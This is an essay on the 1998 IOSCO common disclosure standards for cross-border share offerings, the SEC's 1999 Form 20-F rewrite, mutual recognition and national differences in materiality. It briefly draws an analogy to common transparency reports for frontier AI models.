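# The 1998 IOSCO disclosure standards, the SEC's 1999 rewrite of Form 20-F, and the case for a common frontier AI model report

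## Why securities regulators wanted one document for cross-border share offerings

In September 1998 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a voluntary association of securities regulators, endorsed a common list of disclosures for companies that sell or list shares outside their own country. A year later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rebuilt Form 20-F, its main form for foreign companies, around that list. The aim was to let a company write one document and use it, with small changes, in many countries. Governments that require reports about advanced AI models now face a similar problem.

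### What a prospectus is and what a regulator checks

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must usually first write a prospectus, a document that describes its business, managers, finances and the terms of the sale. *Harmonization of Disclosure Standards for Cross-border Share Offerings* (Hicks, 2002) describes three stages that most countries share: the company prepares the prospectus, a regulator examines it, and the company then distributes it under rules about when and how it may make offers. Sales to a few wealthy or expert investors are mostly exempt from these requirements, because such buyers can demand the information themselves.

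The regulator checks that the prospectus covers every required item, fairly and fully enough for an ordinary investor to make a decision. It does not judge whether the shares are a good buy. Some regulators can reject a prospectus outright, while others can only hold up the sale until the gaps are filled. The depth of the check varies even within one agency. The SEC reviews a first-time seller thoroughly but may not review an established company at all. In a full review, several staff lawyers and accountants read the filing and check whether each required answer is there and whether it is adequate for that particular sale.

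### Why one offering needed several documents

For most of the period after 1950, companies raised money at home, usually by borrowing from banks. That changed quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. International bond issues grew from about $38 billion in 1980 to $254 billion in 1986, according to SEC staff figures cited in *The Internationalization of the Securities Markets* (Seligman 1988). Companies also began to sell large share offerings across borders. In 1984 British Telecommunications sold over 3 billion shares, worth about $4.5 billion, in Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States at once.

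No international securities law governed cross-border share offerings, and no global regulator coordinated the national ones. A company had to satisfy the rules of its home country, where it was organized or had its main listing, and those of each host country where it wanted to sell shares. In 1985 the SEC published a staff comparison of the American, British and Canadian rules. All three countries required a description of the company's business, but only the American rules listed specific items to include, such as the backlog of customer orders and the sources of raw materials. Requirements also differed on managers' experience, pay and shareholdings, on results for separate lines of business, and on how to account for research costs.

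Some of the differences were conflicts that a longer document could not resolve. A British company printed its whole prospectus in national newspapers on the day it announced the sale, made no offers before then, and typically took applications for three to fourteen days. In the United States and Canada, a company could make offers while the regulator was still reviewing the prospectus. In *Internationalization of the Capital Markets*, SEC commissioner Cox (1986) reported complaints that American limits on early publicity interfered with British sales, and that a British queuing system for new issues set a date that the SEC's timetable might not match. Liability also differed. Under American, Ontario and Quebec law, a company was liable for any false or misleading statement in a prospectus, whereas in Britain it could argue in its defence that it had reasonably believed the statement.

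Duplicate filing requirements also hurt investors. A company offering new shares to its existing shareholders can avoid a foreign country's paperwork by excluding the shareholders who live there. Breeden (1991), in *Opening Statement by Richard C. Breeden, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, gave this as one reason to end duplicate filings between the United States and Canada.

### The regulator's dilemma

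Hicks describes the choice facing a regulator whose country has no agreement with others. If it holds foreign companies to the same rules as domestic ones, its investors get equal information about both, but a foreign company that finds the rules too expensive can raise money elsewhere, and other countries may retaliate by restricting access to their markets. Strict rules may also fail to protect domestic investors. The SEC recognized in 1981 that Americans could buy foreign shares directly on foreign exchanges, where they might get less information than an SEC filing would have provided.

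Suppose instead that the regulator relaxes its rules only for foreign companies. Domestic companies then face higher costs than foreign rivals competing for the same money, and some may go abroad for cheaper capital. Regulators elsewhere may relax their own rules to attract more offerings, leading to what critics call a race to the bottom, in which disclosure in some markets becomes too thin to protect investors.

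Hicks is cautious about how likely that last step was. Competition between regulators can also produce useful experiments, and he cites research on European markets in 1999 by Howell Jackson and Eric Pan as a reason to doubt that a race had happened or would happen. The case for cooperation is stronger if it rests instead on the cost of duplicate rules, which one country acting alone can only shift from foreign companies to domestic ones or to investors.

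### Three remedies

By the end of 1999 the SEC had tried three approaches to cross-border share offerings. It had unilaterally created separate, less demanding forms for foreign companies, agreed to mutual recognition with Canada in 1991, and adopted IOSCO's list of common disclosure standards.

For decades the SEC had no special forms for foreign companies' share offerings; its chairman said in 1974 that there had never been enough such offerings to need them. In 1979 the SEC replaced reporting forms from the 1930s with Form 20-F, which it described as "an important step, but only a step" towards international harmonization. Foreign companies used the form to register their securities for trading in the United States, and then as an annual report, due within six months of the end of the financial year. Domestic forms mostly referred companies to a central rulebook, Regulation S-K, but Form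 20-F contained its own questions.

In 1982 the SEC built a set of offering forms around Form 20-F, creating what became known as the foreign integrated disclosure system. It was "integrated" because a company selling new securities could reuse what it had already filed. A newcomer used Form F-1 and answered the Form 20-F questions in full. A company with a longer record or a larger market value could use Form F-2 and give investors its latest Form 20-F. The largest and most established companies could use Form F-3, which referred to the Form 20-F and added the details of the sale. At first Form F-3 was open only to companies with $300 million of voting shares held by outside investors and three years of SEC reporting. In 1994 the SEC lowered those thresholds to $75 million and one year, to match the ones for domestic companies.

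The system was for "foreign private issuers". A company organized abroad lost that status if US residents held more than half of its voting shares and it also had mostly American executives or directors, most of its assets in the United States, or its main administration there. The SEC's *Simplification of Registration and Reporting Requirements for Foreign Companies* (1994) lists the benefits of this status. Foreign private issuers filed no quarterly reports and were exempt from the proxy rules, which govern what a company sends its shareholders before a vote, and from the rules that make insiders report their trades. They could disclose executive pay as a single total if they did so at home. They could keep their home country's accounting, but had to explain and quantify the main differences from American accounting. Seligman thought the concessions on pay and on dealings with insiders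 significantly weakened the protection that domestic rules gave against conflicts of interest.

By 1999 over 1,100 foreign companies were reporting to the SEC, according to a comment on the rewrite of Form 20-F that is repeated in the final rule, the SEC's *International Disclosure Standards* (1999). Not all of them used Form 20-F. The SEC expected only about 600 of these forms a year and estimated that each would take 1,991 hours to prepare. The SEC's concessions to foreign companies made the American document less work to prepare, but a company that also wanted to sell shares in London or Tokyo still had to write separate documents for those markets.

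The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System of 1991 established a form of mutual recognition between the United States and Canada. An eligible Canadian company can sell securities in the United States using the documents that Canadian rules require, and an American company can do the reverse. The home regulator reviews the documents, and the host regulator largely relies on that review. Richard Breeden, then chairman of the SEC, said an offering in both countries would face one regulatory scheme instead of two. As safeguards, the SEC limited the system mostly to large companies, still required companies selling shares or riskier debt to reconcile their accounts to American accounting rules, and left American antifraud law in full force.

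Such an arrangement depends on each regulator's continuing confidence in the other. Hicks describes how the system nearly collapsed in the late 1990s, when some Canadian regulators, especially the Ontario commission, were short of money and experienced staff. Canadian companies were making "southbound-only" offerings, which were sold in the United States but not in Canada. Ontario often approved the documents without a proper review, and the SEC found serious deficiencies in spot checks. The system survived, and under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, the disclosure rules for Canadian companies that use the system still come from home-country standards.

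The European Union also had mutual recognition, and Deutsche Telekom used it for two large share offerings in 1999 and 2000. Italy and Spain insisted on a translation of the entire 145-page prospectus, while some other countries wanted only the summary translated. The company spent months negotiating a simultaneous start. Mutual recognition of the prospectus had not changed the other rules about selling shares, including those on advertising. British and Dutch regulators vetoed an upward slash in an advertisement because it might suggest a rising share price, and French regulators rejected a television spot in which a man in a car wore no seat belt.

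Under common standards, several regulators ask for the same items, and each may still review the document itself. IOSCO was the natural place to agree on such a list. It dates from 1983 and had about 160 members by 1999, including regulators from most of the world's significant markets. Its Technical Committee, made up of 16 agencies from the larger and more international markets, did much of the work on cross-border rules, and a separate committee represented emerging markets. But IOSCO could only recommend a list to its members. The SEC's *International Disclosure Standards* (1999), the February proposal that preceded the final rule, notes that IOSCO's actions do not bind them and that many must pass their own national measures before an IOSCO standard has any effect.

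### Common standards do not imply mutual recognition

Agreeing on what companies must disclose is a separate decision from accepting another regulator's review of those disclosures. The SEC had treated the two as alternatives as early as 1985, when it asked for comments on two ways to make offerings easier across the United States, Britain and Canada. Under the "reciprocal approach", each country would accept a prospectus that met the rules of the company's home country, subject to some minimum standard. Under the "common prospectus approach", the three would first negotiate a shared set of disclosure rules.

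Many of the seventy commenters thought the common prospectus was better in principle because investors could compare companies more easily, but they doubted that the countries would agree on one soon. The majority preferred reciprocity because it was easier to start, and some added that it respected each country's business customs. From an American point of view, the weakness of reciprocity was that investors might get less information than the SEC's own forms required. The common prospectus also left open whether every country would review the document or only one. The SEC chose reciprocity for its first experiment, which became its system with Canada. The NASD, which then supervised American brokers, called that system a hybrid of mutual recognition and harmonization in its *Notice To Members 91-34* (1991). It noted that Canada came first partly because Canadian requirements already resembled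 American ones.

The main arrangements of the 1990s combined the two choices differently:

| Arrangement | Do the countries ask for the same items? | Does the host rely on the home country's review? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC forms for foreign companies before 1999 | No | No |
| US-Canada system | No, though the rules are similar | Yes |
| European Union directives | A shared minimum, with national additions | Yes |
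| IOSCO standards | Yes, for the core items | No |

Hicks reads the last row differently. IOSCO called its standards an "international passport", and he takes the phrase to imply that once one regulator had accepted a document, the others would accept it too. He directs much of his criticism at this second proposal, which he thought politically impossible. His reading has little support in the official texts. In its February proposal, the SEC explained that IOSCO had not designed the standards for mutual recognition, and that under IOSCO's own terms host countries would continue to review documents. A company could send the same core document to ten regulators and still get ten sets of comments. It would save on drafting, and investors would find companies easier to compare, but each regulator would keep the right to reject the document. This made the standards a smaller reform than the passport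 slogan suggested, and probably easier for regulators to accept.

### The same problem in AI

A few AI developers now write about the same model for several governments. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators define the category mainly by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and sometimes also by revenue. A model report is a document the company publishes or files about one model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. US state laws use the term "transparency report". California, New York, Illinois and the EU require these reports in different forms. There are far fewer of these companies than the 1,100 that reported to the SEC in 1999, and readers want to know how dangerous a model is rather than whether to buy a share. But the governments have the same two decisions to make as securities regulators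 did, whether to ask for the same items and whether to rely on each other's review. They could settle the first and leave the second open.

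## Agreeing on the common items: the IOSCO standards of 1998

IOSCO took eleven years to produce its list of common items. In 1987 its Technical Committee began studying how companies sold shares in several countries at once and what problems they had listing on more than one exchange. The main recommendation of its September 1989 report was that regulators should help companies use a single disclosure document, "whether by harmonization of standards, reciprocity or otherwise".

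### From the 1989 report to the 1998 resolution

IOSCO's *International Equity Offers* (1996), a later survey by the same group, reprints the 1989 recommendations. These offer the two routes to a single document that the SEC had put forward in 1985, common standards and reciprocity. The group did not choose between them, but it thought reciprocity might be easier for countries whose rules, though different, followed the same model and had the same purpose. In the two-sentence *Resolution of the Presidents’ Committee on International Equity Offers* (1989), IOSCO's members supported the recommendations and asked the Technical Committee to carry on.

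Besides addressing the single document, the group used its 1989 report to ask regulators to coordinate their timetables for reviewing offerings and to study the rules on supporting a share's price during a sale. It found that national definitions of private sales to selected investors varied so much that it asked for more study instead of recommending a common definition.

The Technical Committee gave the single-document recommendation to its working party on multinational disclosure and accounting. Meredith Cross of the SEC chaired the working party in 1996. Most members came from securities commissions, but the German justice ministry, the Japanese finance ministry and the London and Swiss stock exchanges also had seats. By 2000 the working party represented 17 jurisdictions, according to IOSCO's *Report on Implementation of International Disclosure Standards* (2000). Ten were European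 (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands), four were North American (the United States, Mexico, Ontario and Quebec), and the rest were Japan, Hong Kong and Australia.

Nine of the 17 were members of the European Union and already shared minimum disclosure rules under its directives, which must have made agreement easier. Mexico was the only emerging market among the 17. Other emerging markets had a separate IOSCO committee, which the Technical Committee consulted before it published a draft.

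The SEC's February 1999 proposal describes how IOSCO's members developed the standards. They first compared their national requirements to see where they overlapped, and IOSCO published the comparison in September 1991. They then sought consensus on each topic and drafted standards to match. During those years, much of IOSCO's effort went into a parallel project on accounting standards. A formal consultation draft went to the whole membership in May 1998, and the members endorsed the final text that September at their annual conference in Kenya.

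Neither the SEC nor IOSCO explains in these accounts why the group chose common standards over reciprocity. The 1989 recommendations suggest it may have been because reciprocity suited countries with similar rules, such as the United States and Canada, better than it would suit 17 jurisdictions with different legal traditions.

The record of the bargaining itself is thin. The official histories give dates and results, but they do not tell which regulators proposed or opposed a given item, or what anyone received in return for giving way. A few traces survive in the SEC's explanation of how the list differed from its own rules for foreign companies:

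- The SEC had required foreign companies to name shareholders who owned 10% or more. The common list set the level at 5%, which the SEC attributed to discussions with foreign regulators.
- Under the old American rule, a foreign company could sometimes sell shares on the basis of audited accounts that were 18 months old. During the negotiations it became clear that many other regulators wanted more recent figures, and the common limit became 15 months.
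- The SEC already required companies to report on market risk, meaning their exposure to changes in such things as interest rates and exchange rates. The regulators had no consensus on this subject, so the common list does not cover it.

On the first two points the American rule became stricter. How far other countries moved is harder to trace.

In its resolution endorsing the standards, IOSCO (1998) called them a "high common denominator" of its members' disclosure systems. The phrase is a little odd, because a common denominator is normally what everyone already has, and that would have been a short list. The changes on shareholders and accounts support the word "high", at least compared with what the United States had required of foreign companies. But these changes were not large, and most of the list was familiar to companies already filing in the United States. The SEC estimated that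 preparing Form 20-F would take at most 1,995 hours under the new list, four more than before.

### What the standards covered

IOSCO's *International Disclosure Standards for Cross-Border Offerings and Initial Listings by Foreign Issuers* (1998) has two parts. Part I contains the common items, and Part II collects national requirements that the common items don't cover. The drafters made Part I manageable by limiting it to one kind of security, one kind of company and one kind of document. They gave few reasons for these limits, but most make sense in light of the text and the earlier recommendations.

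The standards apply to equity securities that a company lists on an exchange or sells to the public for cash. Equity here includes ordinary and preference shares, and options and warrants to buy them, but not bonds, even those the holder can exchange for shares. The project had begun as a study of international share offerings, and many of the items make sense only for someone buying part of a company. A bondholder, for example, has less use for a calculation of how far a new issue dilutes existing shareholdings.

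Only foreign companies can use the standards. An offering is "cross-border" if the company directs it to at least one country other than its home country, whether or not it also sells shares at home. IOSCO said in its resolution that the standards would not necessarily replace any country's rules for domestic companies. Regulators could therefore agree to the list without rewriting their domestic law, which would have been a much larger political task. IOSCO also suggested that countries revising their domestic rules might refer to the list.

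Several members narrowed the definition further to protect arrangements they already had. Canada excluded American companies that used the two countries' mutual recognition system, and the United States excluded Canadian companies that did the same. Australia excluded New Zealand companies that were listed, or wanted to list, on an Australian exchange. In the European Union, an offering by an EU company made only within the EU did not count as cross-border. Hong Kong accepted only companies whose main listing was on an exchange that it recognized and that followed accepted disclosure standards.

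The limit on documents was probably the most important. The standards apply to the prospectus or similar document that a company writes for a sale or a first listing, but not to what it must publish afterwards, such as prompt announcements of important news. The 1989 recommendations had already described "major differences" in these continuing duties and traced them to local law, trading systems and attitudes towards disclosure. The regulators avoided one of their harder disagreements by leaving these duties out, but this meant investors would get comparable information on the day of the sale with no assurance that it would stay comparable.

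The drafters also excluded several kinds of transaction and company:

- Takeovers, mergers and offers to exchange one security for another have their own disclosure rules in some countries. A shareholder who has received a takeover bid is also making a different decision from someone who is buying new shares for cash, and may need information about two companies.
- Investment funds sell a share in a portfolio. Questions about factories, raw materials and order books do not suit them.
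- Start-ups with no history of operations could not answer much of the list, which calls for three years of audited accounts and an explanation of past results.

Banks, insurers, mining companies and oil and gas companies could use the standards, but some countries would want more information from them. Stock exchanges also kept their own tests for admitting a company, such as minimum size or profitability, so completing every item did not guarantee a listing.

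### The ten items

Each of the ten items opens with a short statement of its purpose, followed by detailed instructions under the word "Standard". The stated purpose of Item I, for example, is to identify the people involved in the listing or registration. Its standard requires the names, business addresses and functions of directors and senior managers, along with details of the company's advisers and auditors.

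The introductions were useful in cases that the drafters had not foreseen. If a requirement does not fit a company's business or legal form, the company may leave it out but should give equivalent information if it can. Knowing the requirement's purpose from the introduction makes it easier to decide what would be equivalent. The drafters also used the introductions to show what had not been agreed. They warn in the introduction to Item V that some countries may want a forecast, and in the introduction to Item VIII they leave the choice of accounting principles to the host country.

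| Item | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| I. Identity of directors, senior management and advisers | Who runs the company, its main banks and lawyers, and its auditors for the past three years |
| II. Offer statistics and expected timetable | The size and price of the offer, when it opens and closes, and how buyers apply, pay and receive their shares |
| III. Key information | Selected financial figures for five years, capital and debt, the intended use of the money, and risk factors |
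| IV. Information on the company | Its history, products, markets, raw materials, subsidiaries and property, and its dependence on patents or major contracts |
| V. Operating and financial review and prospects | Management's explanation of past results, cash and borrowing, research spending, and current trends |
| VI. Directors, senior management and employees | Experience, pay, terms of office, board committees, staff numbers, and shares held by directors |
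| VII. Major shareholders and related party transactions | Who owns or controls the company, and its dealings with owners, managers and their families |
| VIII. Financial information | Audited accounts for three years, more recent interim accounts where needed, major legal proceedings, and dividend policy |
| IX. The offer and listing | Past share prices, how the shares will be sold, who is selling, dilution, and expenses |
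| X. Additional information | Share capital, the company's constitution, important contracts, currency restrictions, taxes, and where to inspect documents |

The items vary greatly in how much detail they require. Under Item IX, a company must give its highest and lowest share prices for each of the past five years, each quarter of the past two years and each of the past six months. Under Item IV, it need only describe how seasonal its main business is. The drafters set exact requirements where every company has the same kind of figure to report, and allowed more narrative where businesses differ.

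In several places, the standards require a company with nothing to report to say so. For instance, it must include "an appropriate negative statement" if it has no major shareholders or if no director would receive benefits on leaving. Without this rule, a reader could not tell whether a gap meant that the company had nothing to disclose or had overlooked the question.

The list also mixes lasting facts about a company with facts about a particular sale of securities. IOSCO (2001) later separated the two for countries where a company files a general document once a year and adds a short note each time it sells securities. Items IV, V, VI and VIII went into the annual document, and Item II and most of Item IX into the note. Item III was split, with five years of financial figures in the annual document, the use of the money raised in the note, and risk factors in both. European and American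 regulators had each divided the items in very similar ways, so the list's structure was evidently clear enough for different agencies to separate the two kinds of facts consistently.

### Risk factors

Under Item III.D, a company must prominently describe the risks specific to it or its industry that make its offering speculative or highly risky. The section must have the heading "Risk Factors", although headings are generally optional. IOSCO encouraged companies to put the most important risks first but did not require it.

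The standard gives examples of risks that might belong there. A company may have made no profit in recent periods, depend on a few customers or on the expertise of its managers, hold patents that are about to expire, or operate in risky countries. Too few people may trade its shares for buyers to resell them easily. These are only suggestions, and the company decides which risks apply.

The drafters intended the "Risk Factors" section as a summary, with fuller discussion elsewhere in the document. An investor should be able to read there about dependence on one customer, then find the contract under the items on the business or on material contracts. One weakness is that the item does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, and a cautious lawyer can answer it with a long list in which the serious risks are hard to find. The requirement that risks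 be specific discourages such lists, but only if a regulator enforces it.

### The operating and financial review

Accounts can show that profits fell, but they often don't show why. Item V requires managers to explain the company's results for every period the accounts cover and to discuss what they expect to affect the business next. The SEC already required a corresponding section, called management's discussion and analysis.

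The first part covers operating results. If sales have changed materially, the company must explain how much of the change came from prices, the quantity sold and new products. An investor cannot tell from total revenue whether a rise came from higher prices or new customers, and the two may have different prospects. The company must also report unusual events that affected its income, and any material effects of inflation, exchange rates or government policy. If its accounts are in the currency of a country with hyperinflation, it must give the inflation rate for each of the past five years.

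In the second part, the company must describe where its cash comes from, what it owes and when, and whether any legal or economic restrictions prevent its subsidiaries from sending it funds. It must also state that it has enough working capital for its present needs or explain how it will get more. This is one of the few places in the list where managers must give an opinion on a question that matters greatly to a buyer, in this case whether the company can pay its bills.

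In the third part, the company must describe its research and development policy and spending over three years, where these are significant. The last part, on trends, covers recent changes in production, sales, inventory, orders, costs and prices. The company must also discuss, for at least the current financial year, any known trend, commitment or uncertainty that is "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on its business.

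Item V of the common standard required companies to discuss known trends, but not to make forecasts. For example, if a manufacturer's largest customer had announced that it would not renew its contract, the manufacturer would have to discuss the expected loss of sales but would not have to predict next year's profit. Some countries did want forecasts, so the regulators let each country decide whether to ask for them as well.

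### Major shareholders

Item VII is meant to show investors who controls the company and whether those people are using it for their own benefit. The company must name each owner of 5% or more of any class of its voting shares, state how many shares each holds, and report significant changes over the past three years. It must disclose whether these owners have different voting rights from other shareholders, and whether another company, a foreign government or anyone else controls it. It must also describe any arrangement it knows of that could later change who controls it.

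The 5% test applies to the "beneficial owner", who may not be the person named in the share register. Banks and trustees often hold shares for others, so a list of registered names could conceal a dominant investor whose shares are held under several names. The standards therefore treat as a beneficial owner anyone who can direct how the shares are voted or sold, or who receives the economic benefit. They also count shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days. The company has to report only what it knows or can find in public filings, so the disclosure can miss an owner who wants to stay hidden.

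The second part of the item covers dealings between the company and people or businesses close to it, such as its managers, its controlling shareholders and their close families. The company must describe material or unusual transactions over the past three financial years. For loans, it must give the largest amount outstanding during the period, the current amount, the interest rate and the reason for the loan. A buyer can therefore see, for example, whether the company has lent money to its chairman at a low rate.

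Countries had different thresholds for naming shareholders. The SEC used 5% for American companies and 10% for foreign ones. In Britain the threshold was 3% where the company had the information, according to Wolff's *Implementation of International Disclosure Standards*. The drafters chose 5%, but if a company's home country requires it to disclose smaller holdings, the home country's threshold applies.

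This exception suits a single document well, because a British company would name its 3% shareholders in every country where it offered shares and so need only one list. The drafters took the same approach to executive pay. Companies must disclose each person's pay separately unless their home country does not require it and they have not published the figures elsewhere. Both exceptions make companies somewhat harder for investors to compare, but they let each company use the same text everywhere.

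Exceptions that depend on the host country have the opposite effect. The host decides which managers count as "senior" and which accounting principles are acceptable. Every foreign company in one market must then meet the same test, but a company that sells shares in four markets may need four versions of its answer. The accounting exception was much more serious, since it could affect most of the figures in the document.

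### What members agreed to do

In the 1998 resolution, IOSCO recommended that members take all "necessary and appropriate" steps to accept the information in the standards from foreign companies. Some regulators could do this under their existing powers, while others needed new rules or laws. Companies were to check that the standards were in effect in a country before relying on them. A host country could also keep its existing rules for foreign companies and let them choose between those rules and the standards.

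The document was still subject to the host country's review or approval, and it had to be in a language that the host accepted. If something important changed between publication and the sale, the company had to disclose it. Most countries also required a company to disclose any fact that would matter to an investor's decision, even if no item mentioned it. A regulator could allow a company to omit information in limited cases, such as trade secrets.

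IOSCO recommended that companies follow its format and include a table of contents, so that investors could compare documents more easily. But a company could present the same information in a different order and still comply. This flexibility would have helped companies that already had an annual report in another format. It also meant that two complete documents could be hard to read side by side, even though comparability was one of the two benefits IOSCO had promised.

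### The "international passport"

IOSCO was more ambitious in its publicity than in these modest commitments. In a press release of May 27, 1998, which Hicks quotes, it promised a single document that would serve as "an 'international passport' to capital raising and listing" in several countries at once. The consultation draft appeared the same month, and the resolution that the members passed four months later does not contain the phrase.

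The SEC did repeat the passport slogan in February 1999, but with qualifications. It described a core document that several countries might accept with "a minimum of national tailoring", and added that its own review procedures would not change. Hicks thought the slogan implied mutual recognition, but an ordinary passport is only a standard document that border officers in many countries recognize, and any of them can still turn the traveller away. In that sense, the slogan describes the 1998 text fairly well, although a company executive who saw the press release could easily have expected more.

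Even the smaller promise was incomplete. Wolff, who refers to the "so-called" passport, thought a common prospectus would be impossible until countries also agreed on accounting standards. He still considered the common items worth having, because any future common prospectus would need them.

Separate reviews could also lead regulators to apply the common standards differently. The American law firm Rogers & Wells warned the SEC about this in a comment letter that Hicks quotes. It wrote that experienced lawyers could read a document that answered every IOSCO item and still predict which passages the SEC would question. Regulators elsewhere would question other passages. As companies learned what each agency wanted, the firm expected the standards to "diverge from jurisdiction to jurisdiction", even though the official text stayed the same. IOSCO had no body that could settle such differences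 with a binding interpretation.

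## Setting aside what could not be agreed: national annexes, materiality and accounting

The regulators could leave some differences between their rules unsettled by putting them in Part II of the 1998 standards, a national annex to the core items. The annex describes some countries' rules on 20 matters and takes up 35 pages, slightly more than the core items and their introduction.

### What Part II contains

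Materiality comes first in Part II because the core items rely on the idea and countries define it differently. IOSCO put other matters there if they concerned a particular industry, if only a few countries asked about them, or if countries wanted such different information that a company would do better to read each country's rules.

Most of the rare requirements were small. Only the United States required companies to disclose arrangements to protect directors from the cost of legal claims, and only Hong Kong required them to disclose which other exchanges would list the shares. The industry-specific requirements were longer but affected fewer companies. In Australia, for example, a listed mining company that reported its ore reserves had to follow a detailed code written by professional and industry bodies.

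Rules on forecasts, for example, varied widely between countries. Part II warns that some countries may prohibit them, although none of the countries it describes did. Luxembourg required a company that could not supply three years of accounts to provide three years of forecasts, prepared or reviewed by an independent expert. Hong Kong required accountants to examine any profit forecast that a company chose to publish. Japan neither required nor prohibited forecasts. The SEC encouraged them if they had a reasonable basis, and American law gave some protection from liability if they turned out to be wrong.

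Many countries also wanted someone to take formal responsibility for the document, but they differed on who should do it and what that person should say. In the European Union, the directors usually declared that to the best of their knowledge the document was accurate and left out nothing important. Hong Kong's directors also had to confirm that they had made all reasonable enquiries. Mexico wanted statements from the board, the management, the broker and an outside lawyer. A company could attach all of these statements to one document without changing its answer to any core item.

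The entries vary widely in length and detail. Materiality gets more than seven pages, but Japan's entry on cover pages only cites a form in a ministerial ordinance, which a foreign company would have to find for itself. Even a short entry can create a lot of work. One sentence in Part II records that the European Union wanted much of the information in Items IV, V, VI and VIII for the parent company alone as well as for the whole group of companies, if the separate information was material.

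Part II was also deliberately incomplete. IOSCO included only certain countries, as illustrations, and told companies to check whether the rules had changed and whether other countries had lists of their own. The SEC called Part II a "sample compilation of national requirements". A company that answered every core item and every relevant entry in Part II therefore could not be sure that its document was complete.

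### Materiality

Most countries impose a general duty to disclose important facts that no specific item covers, and materiality is the test for which facts must be disclosed under it. Australia relied almost entirely on this duty, because its law generally required no specific items and instead required companies to include whatever investors would reasonably need.

The regulators did not try to write a common definition of materiality. Several of the national tests came from legislation or, in the United States, from the Supreme Court, so a committee of regulators could not have changed them. Part II reproduces or summarizes the tests, which differ enough in wording to produce different answers.

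Suppose a profitable maker of bottling machines is about to sell shares in five markets. Just before it publishes its prospectus, its board learns that the chief executive never finished the engineering degree he has claimed for twenty years. The board reprimands him but keeps him in the job. The draft describes his business experience accurately and does not mention the degree. The company's bankers expect the news to move the share price by less than 1%.

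| Market | What the rule asked in 1998 | Must the company disclose the false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Would a reasonable shareholder be substantially likely to consider the fact important, as a significant change to the "total mix" of information? | Probably |
| Ontario | Would the fact significantly affect the market price or value of the shares? | Doubtful |
| Australia | Would investors reasonably need the fact for an informed assessment of the company's finances and prospects? | Doubtful |
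| European Union | Do investors need the fact for an informed assessment of the company's finances and prospects? | Arguable |
| Hong Kong | The same as the European Union, but the assessment also covers the company's activities and management | Probably |

These answers are only readings of the texts, and a court might disagree. Under the American test, a fact is material if it would carry real weight in a shareholder's decision, even if it would not change that decision. Many shareholders would care that the person running the company had lied about himself. In Ontario the company could cite its bankers' estimate to argue that the effect on the price was not significant.

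The other three rules are similar, but a single word can affect how easily someone can argue for disclosure. Hong Kong's rule mentioned management, so it clearly covered a fact about the chief executive's honesty. In Australia and the European Union, someone arguing for disclosure would have to show that his dishonesty affected the company's prospects.

EU law did not use the word "material". In an example from Part II, it covered information about a company's finances that would have put off an investor of average intelligence or at least influenced the share price. The example does not require that influence to be significant, so the case for disclosure may have been a little stronger under EU law than in Ontario.

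The United States did not always have the strictest rules. One US rule let a company omit a damages claim worth no more than 10% of its current assets. Japan also used numerical thresholds for some disclosures. According to the European Union's entry, mechanical percentage tests were not acceptable, so a company would have had to consider a claim worth 8% individually.

Some facts are material under any of these tests. Hicks gives the extreme example of a prospectus that describes the directors' careers but omits that all of them have served prison sentences for securities fraud. The differences between the tests matter in borderline cases, where a fact is informative about a company but has little measurable effect on its value.

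A company could still use a single document under different materiality tests, because it could write for the broadest test and use the same text everywhere. Various countries also required a company to publish any information important to shareholders that it had made public in another market. If the bottling company disclosed the false degree in New York, it might therefore have to disclose it elsewhere. Fear of liability also encouraged broader disclosure. According to Part II, American liability rules encouraged companies to take a broad view of materiality, and advisers in the European Union usually recommended disclosing doubtful items.

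This solution makes documents longer, and it works only if the company knows which test is broadest for each fact. Two regulators can also still read the same document differently. Hicks points out that SEC staff could draw on decades of decisions about materiality, while many other regulators had no such experience. For this reason, Wolff expected some national tailoring to continue even if every country adopted identical items.

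### Leaving information out and adding it later

Under the core standards, a regulator might let a company omit trade secrets, as well as information that the law required it to keep secret or that it could not disclose for reasons of public policy. A company with a classified defence contract, for example, could not be expected to summarize the contract's terms.

Part II shows how differently countries handled such requests. In the European Union, a regulator could allow a company to omit information if it was of minor importance, or if disclosing it would be against the public interest or would seriously harm the company. Omissions to prevent harm to the company were allowed only if they were not likely to mislead the public about essential facts. Part II mentions no such condition for omissions in the public interest.

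Mexico let a company ask permission to withhold information that gave it a competitive advantage, unless the information concerned something already done. A company might therefore keep a planned acquisition secret but not a completed one. The American entry deals only with omitting or replacing financial statements.

The core items do not require a company to tell readers when it has left something out with a regulator's permission. In the European Union, a company might have to explain that an omission was of minor importance, but it could do so in a private letter to the regulator. This gap is strange because the same standard requires a company to say so if it has no major shareholders. An investor who finds no mention of an important contract cannot tell whether the company has no such contract or has permission not to describe it.

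The same regulators were firmer two years later, when they reviewed a set of international accounting standards. One standard let a company leave out information that would seriously damage its position in a dispute. In IOSCO's *IASC Standards* (2000), the regulators accepted that such cases would arise, but they thought regulators should review the omission rather than leave the decision to the company and its auditor alone.

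Ontario already had a procedure of this kind for news that arose after a company was listed. A company could report a material change confidentially if publishing it would cause undue harm, but it had to give written reasons and renew them every ten days for as long as it wanted to keep the change confidential.

Countries also differed on how a company should update or correct its document between publication and the sale. Part II describes several ways of doing so:

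- In the European Union, the company had to publish a supplement, which the regulator first had to approve. The duty ended when trading in the shares began.
- In Mexico, a press release was enough.
- In Australia, the company had to file a supplementary or replacement prospectus as soon as practicable. It could also use one to correct minor errors.

The common list gave companies the same content to disclose but did not coordinate the timing. A company selling shares in all three places could describe a factory fire once but would have to publish that description by three procedures. It could issue a press release in Mexico the same day and still be waiting for approval in Europe.

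### Accounting on a separate track

The largest exclusion, the choice of accounting rules, has no entry of its own in Part II. Goodwill shows how much that choice can matter. It is the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of the assets it can identify, and at the time companies charged it against profit over several years. A company with $400 million of goodwill would report a charge of $20 million a year over 20 years, or $10 million a year over 40. The international standard presumed a life of no more than 20 years but let a company argue for longer. Some regulators objected to longer periods and expected to require a recalculation. Two prospectuses could therefore describe a business in the same words and report different profits.

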